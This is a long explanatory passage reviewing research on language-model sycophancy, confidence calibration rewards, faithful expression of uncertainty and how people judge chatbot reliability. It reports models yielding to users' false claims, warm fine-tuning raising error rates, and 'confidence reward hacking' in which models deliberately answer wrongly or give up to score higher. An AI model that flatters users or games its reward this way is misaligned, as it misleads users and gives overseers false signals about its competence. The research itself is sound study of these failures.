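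Repeating a false claim can change a model's answer because next-token probabilities depend on the whole conversation, which by then contains the claim many times. Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) had already found, in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, that repeated false information made GPT-3.5 more uncertain and could turn right answers from Mistral and Llama models into wrong ones. When the Arizona researchers showed the seven models their own mistaken replies in a new conversation, four, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their mistakes. The mistakes apparently came from the conversation rather than from missing knowledge, so a user who suspects the conversation has misled the model can ask again in a new chat.

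The study is weak evidence about how much drift remains in the assistants of late 2026, because all seven models date from early 2025 or before and the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already very large.

### Does rewarding agreement damage calibration?

Training a model to agree with false claims might also make it overconfident on ordinary questions. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. One copy was trained on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. Another was trained with reinforcement learning that gave 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. All versions then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions that contained no user opinion.

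| Version | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Rewarded for agreement | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

The calibration error rose by 0.006 (p = 0.38). If the training had no effect on calibration, chance would produce a difference at least this large 38% of the time. The experiment therefore did not find the "collapse" in the paper's title, which Sahoo expects from stronger training. After Sahoo corrected all three versions with a method related to temperature scaling, the sycophantic version had an error of 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the version trained on correct answers and 0.060 for the original model.

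The result doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless to calibration. The training was short, and before it began, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The test questions also don't measure how confident the model is just after it has given in to a user, when misleading confidence would do the most harm.

### Warmth and accuracy

Developers also train assistants to be friendly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, Nature, 2026) examines whether this changes more than their tone. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies more warmly without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

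The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above this average. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Most of the increase in errors therefore appeared even without a false belief to agree with, so sycophancy explains only part of it.

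Warmth is the likely cause. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and their accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. The warm models, except the smallest, did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of fine-tuning it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

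Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often trade honesty for kindness in conversation, and that models learn this trade-off. Commercial developers use more elaborate training, which might avoid it. The researchers propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

### Giving way and justified revision

A model that never changed its answer would be no better, because users are sometimes right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy as a failure of a useful ability, revising answers in light of new information. The failure lies in giving an unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves. Bayes' rule gives the right weight:

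$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{objection})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{objection})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose users object to 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An objection should then lower a model's confidence from 90% to 75%, so the model should keep its answer but express more doubt. If its confidence started at 70%, it should fall to 44%, and the model should reconsider. If users object to right and wrong answers at the same rate, an objection should not change the model's confidence. A proof or a genuine quotation from a drug's dosage table should lower confidence much more than a bare objection, because users can rarely produce one against a right answer.

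By this rule, a model should give up loosely held answers more often than firmly held ones when a user objects. Yao and colleagues found that when the objection included an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up loosely and firmly held answers about equally often, which suggests that they were complying rather than weighing evidence.

Researchers separate the two kinds of change in several ways. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only questions that a model answers correctly both in the original order and after the options are swapped, then adds a wrong opinion without any argument. Tan and colleagues test misleading and corrective persuasion side by side. Citations are a harder case because it is reasonable to give weight to a real one, but a model without search often can't check whether it is real. *SWAY* (2026) notes an earlier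 finding that objections with citations trigger sycophancy most effectively.

Whether objections help or harm overall depends on both kinds of change. If a model is right on a share *a* of questions, drops right answers at a rate *c* and corrects wrong ones at a rate *k*, objecting to every answer raises accuracy only if

$$(1-a)\,k > a\,c$$

If a model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, then dropped 10% of its right answers and corrected 40% of its wrong ones when users pushed back, it would lose 7 right answers and gain 12, finishing at 75. If it started with 90 right answers, the same rates would leave it at 85, because it would lose 9 and gain 4. A model trained never to change its answers would stay at 70 in the first case instead of reaching 75.

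*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between giving way and self-correction depends on the length of the reply. When models had to answer briefly, the two rose and fell together, so suppressing one suppressed the other. When models had room to reason, the two no longer moved together, and self-correction became the larger effect. Tests that allow only a short reply, including some of those above, may therefore make objections look more harmful than they are for reasoning models.

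The same problem affects remedies. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* warns that methods that reduce sycophancy can make a model less responsive to context in general. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. In the example with raters who prefer agreement 55% of the time, a penalty of 0.20 would keep the rate of such replies at 20% instead of 65%. The penalty does not apply when the user is right, but it requires knowing during training which beliefs are false and detecting agreement reliably. Tan and colleagues instead train on examples of both good and bad persuasion, which A*STAR's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) describes as a way to balance accepting the good and resisting the bad.

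Even a model that holds its position may not get the correction across. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticized sycophancy research for not examining how people perceive the replies. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) has since studied this with 300 crowdworkers. It found that models often added hedges and affirmative phrases to their corrections, and that readers could mistake disagreement with the user for neutrality or even agreement.

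## Can models be trained to state their confidence accurately?

Training that rewards only correct answers can leave a model's stated confidence uninformative. After one model was trained this way at MIT, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Developers can instead make the stated confidence part of the reward, but the results depend heavily on the exact reward formula and are much better on familiar kinds of question than on new ones.

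### A reward that favours the true probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer, analyse its own uncertainty and then state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward was

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong one with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

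Suppose the answer has a chance *p* of being right, meaning that the model is right at this rate on cases it can't tell apart. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model scores highest by stating the true chance. The remaining term, *p*², grows with *p*, so the model also scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right.

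A small change to the formula destroys this property. Sahoo, in an appendix to the paper on sycophancy training, suggests adding a penalty to the reward to protect calibration:

$$r = -|q - a|$$

Here *q* is the probability that the model gives its chosen option, not a number it writes. The penalty is zero when a right answer has 100% confidence or a wrong one has 0%, which sounds reasonable. But the model doesn't know in advance which case it is in, and the expected value is

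$$\mathbb{E}[r] = -p(1-q) - (1-p)q = -p + (2p-1)\,q$$

This is a straight line in *q*. It rises if *p* is above 0.5 and falls if *p* is below, so the best confidence is always 100% or 0%. At *p* = 0.7 the two formulas give:

| Confidence | Correctness minus squared error | Absolute-error penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| 50% | 0.45 | −0.50 |
| 70% | 0.49 | −0.42 |
| 90% | 0.45 | −0.34 |
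| 100% | 0.40 | −0.30 |

Sahoo did not test the penalty. Training with it would push a model that is right 70% of the time towards certainty, the kind of overconfidence it was meant to correct. Adding a reward for correctness wouldn't help, because that reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, *q*. The absolute error wouldn't cause this problem if *q* were compared with the model's success rate over many attempts at the same question, since −|*q* − 0.7| is highest at *q* = 0.7.

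### What the squared-error reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that need facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the facts required to answer. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
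|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy by about one point and removed nearly all the calibration error on familiar questions. Most of the effect came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward reached 0.09 even without the analysis.

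The test was somewhat favourable, because a model can learn to notice that a paragraph is missing. The training also seems to have brought out information the model already had. On the familiar questions, the average token probability of the correctness-only model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for the trained confidence. But that probability was badly overconfident, and its AUROC was only 0.60 on the other question sets.

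### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Cross-entropy is also a proper scoring rule, so it might seem to be an equally good choice. But if the reward is correctness minus this loss, a model that states its true chance *p* earns on average

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

At *p* = 0.5 the expected reward is −0.19. If the model instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states a confidence near 0%, it gets about 0. Deliberate failure therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. Doubling the squared-error term creates the same problem below 50%.

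Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in practice. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy after training with different rewards. The first two columns are for questions with some paragraphs removed at random, and the last is for the easier part of DeepMath-103K, a mathematics dataset.

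| Reward | Paragraphs removed, easy | Paragraphs removed, hard | Mathematics, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With twice the squared error, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, which fits with it giving up where it was likely to fail. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is honest, but the model could have answered some of the questions it gave up on. The hacking wasn't universal, since on another mathematics set the log loss lowered accuracy on easy problems only from 95.4% to 93.9%.

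Tan and colleagues also prove which rewards are safe, and their result connects calibration rewards to the penalised tests of Kalai and colleagues. In such a test, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence above which answering pays. Imagine that a model's stated confidence *c* enters its answer in every test with a threshold below *c*. If the test with threshold *t* has a weight of 2(1 − *t*), the totals for right and wrong answers are

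$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

Damani and colleagues used these same rewards. Stating an honest confidence is therefore like declining exactly the tests on which the penalty for an error would be too high.

Other weights give other safe rewards, so a developer can choose which mistakes to penalize more. If all thresholds have equal weight, the reward is *c* for a right answer and *c* + log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the expected reward is then 0.130 lower if it states 90% than if it states 70%, and 0.047 lower if it states 50%. With squared error, it is 0.04 lower in both cases. The heavier penalty for overconfidence might suit a medical service, where overconfidence does more harm. Models that Tan and colleagues trained with such rewards tended to be less overconfident.

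However, the equal-weight reward also cut accuracy on the easy mathematics problems from 53% to 33%, although in theory it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly. The proofs describe the best possible behaviour under a reward, which training may not reach.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before it reasons, a model can only judge how hard a question looks, but afterwards it can also judge its own solution. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state their confidence at both points. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the target for its early confidence is 60% in every attempt, while the target for its late confidence is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the others. Both statements are scored by squared error, and a separate reward for correctness discourages the model from failing on purpose.

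They trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table gives results for the larger one. For the model that states two confidences, the table uses the later one.

| Training | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | TriviaQA, ECE | SimpleQA, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| Early confidence only | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
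| Late confidence only, squared error | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| Both | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

The model with only early confidence is a real case of Model B from the 100-question example. Its ECE on mathematics is almost the lowest in the table, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Stating both confidences helped more clearly on new subjects than on mathematics, where the differences at this size are small. Finlay and colleagues chose which stage of training to report by its results on the same mathematics questions, which inflates the results of all the methods there. To test whether the choice of targets mattered, they swapped the two. The swapped version was slightly better calibrated on mathematics for the smaller model, but worse on all three other question sets for both models.

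Reasoning changed the model's confidence only a little. On the new subjects, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong, so its final confidence mostly reflected the confidence it had before reasoning.

### When calibration improves but discrimination does not

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three open models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Suppose a model answers 40% of some kind of question correctly, but states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 attempts and 40% in the other. Stating 40% earns a higher reward, but happens so rarely that the push towards it is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated both values equally often.

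A model can lower its calibration error by stating a few high confidence values whose average roughly matches its accuracy, without learning to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Under the squared-error reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easy one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. With another calibration method, C3RL, the ECE on mathematics fell from 0.344 to 0.281, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also fell, from 0.72 to 0.68.

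The paper's claim that AUROC did not improve during training with the squared-error reward is too general. Its averages over eight mathematics test sets show a rise from 0.72 to 0.82. The claim is closer to true on the eight sets from other subjects, where AUROC rose only from 0.66 to 0.69.

The proposed remedy is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question from the starting model and give each answer a confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's correctness (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average confidence still equals the 60% success rate. The training examples contain every confidence value equally often. The model learns to state low confidence after its wrong answers, but it learns reasoning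 only from the right ones.

The extra stage improved average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods in the comparison. With the squared-error reward, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On other subjects, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182 and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. Fine-tuning alone was not enough, because on other subjects it reduced the original model's ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

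Even the combined training leaves a large discrimination gap outside mathematics. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold about half of its correct answers to avoid most of its errors.

### Expressing the model's own doubt

All these rewards require questions with known answers. Sahoo notes that open-ended text usually has no known answer, and suggests using agreement among a model's own answers instead. This would train a model for faithful uncertainty, which is a different target from calibration.

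Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions of a certain type, and gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question. A calibration reward teaches it to say "60%". Faithful uncertainty requires it to say that it is certain, because its answer never varies. In this case the calibrated statement is more useful to a user.

Yona and colleagues argue for faithful uncertainty partly by showing how hedging helps users. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it can only answer or decline, it must either assert 40 falsehoods or withhold 60 right answers. If it gives all 100 with a suitable expression of doubt, the user gets the 60 right answers and a warning that any answer may be wrong. The paper compares such a model to a doctor whom patients trust because the doctor distinguishes a diagnosis from a hypothesis. This is a good argument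 for expressing doubt, but it assumes that 60% internal confidence means a 60% chance of being right, so it supports stating calibrated confidence just as well as stating internal confidence.

The better argument for faithful uncertainty is that developers can measure it without an answer key, by sampling more answers and checking how many contradict the first. They can therefore use it as a training target on obscure or open-ended questions, where calibration training lacks the correct answers it needs.

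Current models are far from this target. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use phrases such as "I think" consistently, even if people would read them differently. For each model and question set, they calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase, measured by agreement among samples, and used it to predict the model's confidence in new sentences containing that phrase. For GPT-5, the average error was 11 percentage points on the same kind of question and 26 on other kinds. The ranking of phrases by confidence was fairly stable across question sets, but for most models much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge. The ranking of the hedges alone was much less stable.

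### Training with metacognitive feedback

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes training models directly to express uncertainty faithfully. The model writes an answer with a confidence score after each sentence, and the reward depends partly on how well each score matches the consistency with which the model's other samples support that sentence. The reward also includes correctness, ordinary calibration and format.

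The new element is that the model must also predict how faithful its scores were. If *F* is the share of sentences whose score was close to the measured confidence, and *F̂* is the model's prediction of that share, its self-judgement earns

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$$

When an answer is more faithful than the average of its group, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. Suppose three of an answer's four scores were close, so *F* is 0.75. The multiplier is 2 if the model predicted 0.75 and 1.75 if it predicted 0.25. Training therefore reinforces faithful answers most when the model also predicted their faithfulness accurately.

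The training used 2,000 questions from one trivia set, PopQA, and the tests used ten sets that included mathematics and science. The table gives average faithfulness, where 1 is perfect. The prompted versions had instructions encouraging the model to reflect on its uncertainty.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, same rewards without self-judgement | 0.51 | 59% |
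| Qwen3-8B, with self-judgement | 0.83 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same rewards without self-judgement | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with self-judgement | 0.84 | 41% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.70 | 78% |

The abstract claims an improvement of "up to 63%" over standard reinforcement learning, but that figure is for Qwen, which did worse with standard training than with no training. For Llama the improvement was 9%. With standard training, Qwen learned the trivia set well, scoring 0.75, but scored only 0.20 on a hallucination-detection test. With self-judgement it scored 0.82 on that test, so the method greatly improved transfer.

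It is less certain that better self-knowledge caused the improvement. Even a poor prediction usually gives a multiplier well above 1, so part of the gain could come from putting more weight on faithful answers. The same paper also introduced the score, which measures nearly the same thing as the main training reward.

Improving faithfulness can worsen ordinary calibration. With self-judgement, Llama's Brier score, which here compares its internal confidence with correctness, was 0.26, worse than the 0.20 from standard reinforcement learning. Qwen's score was better with self-judgement (0.19) than with standard reinforcement learning (0.26).

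Few people want a percentage after every sentence, so Liu and colleagues use another model to turn the confidence scores into words. For each score, this second model picks from a list of suitable phrases and adapts them to the reader. Faithfulness hardly changed, at 0.83 for Qwen and 0.82 for Llama. Because the rewriting is a separate step, a developer can change the wording for lawyers or children without retraining the original model.

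### Three objections to faithful uncertainty

A faithful model can be confident and wrong. In Ding's tests on graduate science questions, nearly half of the answers on which GPT-4.1's samples largely agreed were wrong. A perfectly faithful GPT-4.1 would have expressed high confidence in all of those answers. Yona and colleagues therefore see faithful uncertainty as a complement to teaching models more facts.

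A model might also learn to express doubt without sensing anything about its own state. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions something obscure. The transfer from trivia to mathematics in the study by Liu and colleagues counts against such a simple rule but doesn't exclude a more complicated one. Better tests would alter the model's internal state and check whether its expressed doubt changes, or check whether another model could predict that doubt equally well from the question alone. A model that bases its doubt on the question alone harms users only when that shortcut fails.

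The third objection is that training examples can teach the wrong level of confidence. People rarely express doubt in the authoritative text that base models learn from, so developers have to teach hedging by example. An example that answers "I don't know" teaches false doubt if the model has already learned the fact or learns it later, and an example that states a fact confidently can teach false confidence. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox.

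Reinforcement learning avoids much of this problem because it remeasures the model's agreement or success rate as training proceeds. The fine-tuning stage with 50 sampled answers is more exposed because its labels describe the starting model. That model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 59% to 67% by the end of reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning can also correct the confidence learned from the old labels. With any of these methods, the model's stated confidence may still become inaccurate if a developer later teaches it new facts or trains it on the preferences of people who like decisive answers.

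### New subjects, long answers and products

The gains carry over to new subjects, but unevenly. This is clearest on SimpleQA, where the 30-billion-parameter model that Finlay and colleagues trained was right only about 5% of the time. After correctness-only training, it was almost certain of every answer. Training with both confidences reduced its calibration error from 0.942 to 0.399, so it still overstated its chances of being right by about 40 percentage points. The model had trained only on mathematics, and developers of a general assistant would use a wider range of questions. But they can't include every subject that users will ask about, and users most need to be warned about possible errors when they ask about obscure facts.

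Faithfulness seems to generalize better than calibration. When Liu and colleagues trained on mathematics, answerability or hallucination-detection tasks instead of trivia, the average score across the ten sets was still at least 0.80. A model's agreement with itself is the same kind of quantity in every subject, whereas the relation between its confidence and the truth can change completely.

Long answers need more than one confidence estimate, because a biography may contain a well-known birthplace and an invented date. *LoVeC* (2025) used reinforcement learning to add these estimates to long factual texts, and reports that the skill carried over to new domains and to short answers. It covered only factual accuracy and left code, law and healthcare to later work. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people nearly always preferred the rewritten hedges to those of an earlier fine-tuning method,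 whose phrases were repetitive in long texts. Because they were judging qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, their preference doesn't show that they would rely on the right sentences.

Yona and colleagues add that a single confidence score doesn't show why a model is unsure. The question may be ambiguous or the model may fail to recall the fact, and the user should do different things in each case. They also answer the objection that customers prefer decisive assistants by suggesting local warnings, such as a flag on one date or one line of code, which needn't interrupt the rest of the answer.

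Longer replies are probably not the main obstacle to using this training in products. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, replies from the model trained with the calibration reward averaged 249 tokens with the written analysis of uncertainty and 113 without it, compared with 92 for the model rewarded only for correctness. The shorter version kept most of the calibration gain on familiar questions. A larger obstacle is that only a company with access to a model's parameters can train it this way. The calibration rewards above have been tried only on models with at most 30 billion parameters, answering one question at a time. Finlay and colleagues leave tool use and longer conversations to future work, so it remains open whether a model's stated confidence would stay accurate after a web search returns conflicting pages or a user objects to a correct answer.

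## Do people's judgements of a model's reliability match the facts?

Training a model to express its confidence accurately helps only if users interpret that confidence correctly. Experiments show that other cues, such as fluency, length, speed and tone, also change how much people trust an answer, although most of these cues look the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

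*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can tell from a model's text whether its answer is right. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also computed the model's own confidence from its token probabilities, but did not show it to participants. The study was later published in Nature Machine Intelligence (UC Irvine, 2025).

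| Model and questions | Model's answers right | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, although the model's probabilities separated the two fairly well. People's estimates were also much worse calibrated than the model's confidence, and on the multiple-choice questions their mistakes were mostly from trusting the model too much.

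Part of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked them to cover all levels of model confidence, so the sets contained more hard questions than usual, and people who expected a model's normal performance would have overestimated its accuracy. The choice of questions can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on average accuracy.

A better reason for the low AUROC is how the explanations were produced. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the model's most probable option, right or wrong, and prompted the model to explain it. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so they had little besides these explanations to judge by.

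In the second experiment, the researchers showed 179 other people a statement beginning "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People's estimates closely followed the stated confidence. They were also higher with long explanations than with short ones, and lowest with none. But the extra text did not help people spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the nine-word statement of confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

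Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where it did, for example where "I am not sure" appeared with an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. This is encouraging, but the researchers selected these ratings afterwards. No participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on one.

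Although participants could recognise doubtful answers, their own answers did not improve, even in the matched subset. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Speed, reputation and warmth

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied how people infer confidence when nobody states it. In seven experiments with 506 participants, people watched human and AI agents make choices, mostly simple visual judgements rather than chatbot replies, and rated how confident each agent seemed. Agents that chose quickly, or whose choices looked easy, seemed more confident. People also rated the AI agents as more confident than the humans, even when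 both behaved identically. This gap was smaller when the task was to recognise emotions, and in a further experiment the researchers traced the gap to people's prior beliefs about what the agents could do.

Response speed is a poor cue to how sure a language model is, though it is a reasonable one between people, who tend to hesitate when unsure. The model does the same amount of computing for a token to which it assigns a probability of 99% as for one to which it assigns 30%, and the user's wait depends mainly on the length of the text and how busy the server is. A long wait may mean that the question was difficult for a reasoning model, or that many people were using the service.

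People can also judge a slow reply favourably. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes an experiment in which brief delays made a chatbot seem more thoughtful and useful. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* reports that participants who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the chatbot more highly than those who waited 2 seconds, although the content was identical. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns how sure an agent seems rather than how good its answer seems. But a developer could make answers seem better just by adding a delay.

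A model's reputation has some connection to its accuracy, because people may have seen it do well before. But reputation applies equally to every answer. Someone who trusts a model because it is usually right is like a user of Model B, which gave every answer 70% in the 100-question example.

A friendly tone may raise people's trust in a model while its accuracy falls. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* reports a Penn State experiment in which 477 people used a health assistant that gave them some false information, including a claim that ginger can outperform chemotherapy. Participants whose version made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually trusted its answers more than those given a flat, instant version, even when the answers were false. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models made more errors after being fine-tuned to be warmer.

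### Confidence labels and sources

Developers could replace these cues with explicit ones. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied labels that show a chatbot's confidence or its sources. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 8 people, surveyed 1,000 American users of AI and ran an experiment with 5,151 more.

The interviewees, who were between 16 and 29 years old, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was correct, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during their interviews. A user who takes "85%" to mean "already checked" will check too little even if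 the number is perfectly calibrated.

In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot reply about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The researchers randomly chose whether the reply was right or wrong. The wrong replies recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied two numbers that should have been divided, or gave a starting dose five times too high. Below the reply, participants saw a high- or low-confidence label, the same label in a larger bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing.

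On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. The wrong answers were fluent and looked just like the right ones, and most people evidently didn't notice the errors. Among participants who saw an expression of confidence, high confidence raised the rating from 3.62 to 3.77. The confidence shown was randomly assigned, yet it affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

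People gave medical answers lower ratings than the others. This caution is sensible for a risky subject, but they applied it to both right and wrong doses.

The labels also affected trust, which was highest with plain confidence labels and lowest with percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and many comparisons with the unlabelled version showed no clear difference. Higher trust doesn't indicate a better design here, because about half of the answers were wrong.

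The researchers then told participants whether the reply had been correct and asked about trust again. Trust no longer differed between the types of label, while the difference in trust between right and wrong answers grew to 1.9 standard deviations. This is to be expected, because a label is evidence about whether an answer is right, and someone who already knows doesn't need it. Labels can still matter to chatbot users, who usually have to act before anyone tells them whether an answer is right.

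The experiment shows that people give some weight to a confidence label without knowing whether it is reliable, since nobody saw enough replies to find out. It can't show whether accurate labels would help, because the researchers assigned confidence at random, so a high label was as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one.

Source icons had a similar effect. They earned the second-highest trust, although participants saw only a screenshot and couldn't open the sources. One interviewee thought a link made it seem as if the system had done research. As noted in the discussion of search, a cited page may not support the claim, so a link is weak evidence until somebody reads the page.

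People often don't read the evidence that comes with an answer. In the survey of 1,000 users, 95% said that they check answers some of the time, but only 14 people said that they always do. Interviewees admitted to skipping the sources when in a hurry. In the Penn State experiment, showing a button for checking a claim made almost no difference by itself, and half of the people who could choose whether to use it did. Those who checked trusted the chatbot much less afterwards, which was the right response because its information was false. Earlier research that Warren and colleagues review suggests that people engage more with evidence that they can unfold inside the reply than with links to other sites.

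### Giving an answer instead of "I don't know"

Access to an AI can also change how people judge their own knowledge. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, those working alone declined 36% of the time, and those who could ask an AI model declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the rates were 44% and 3%.

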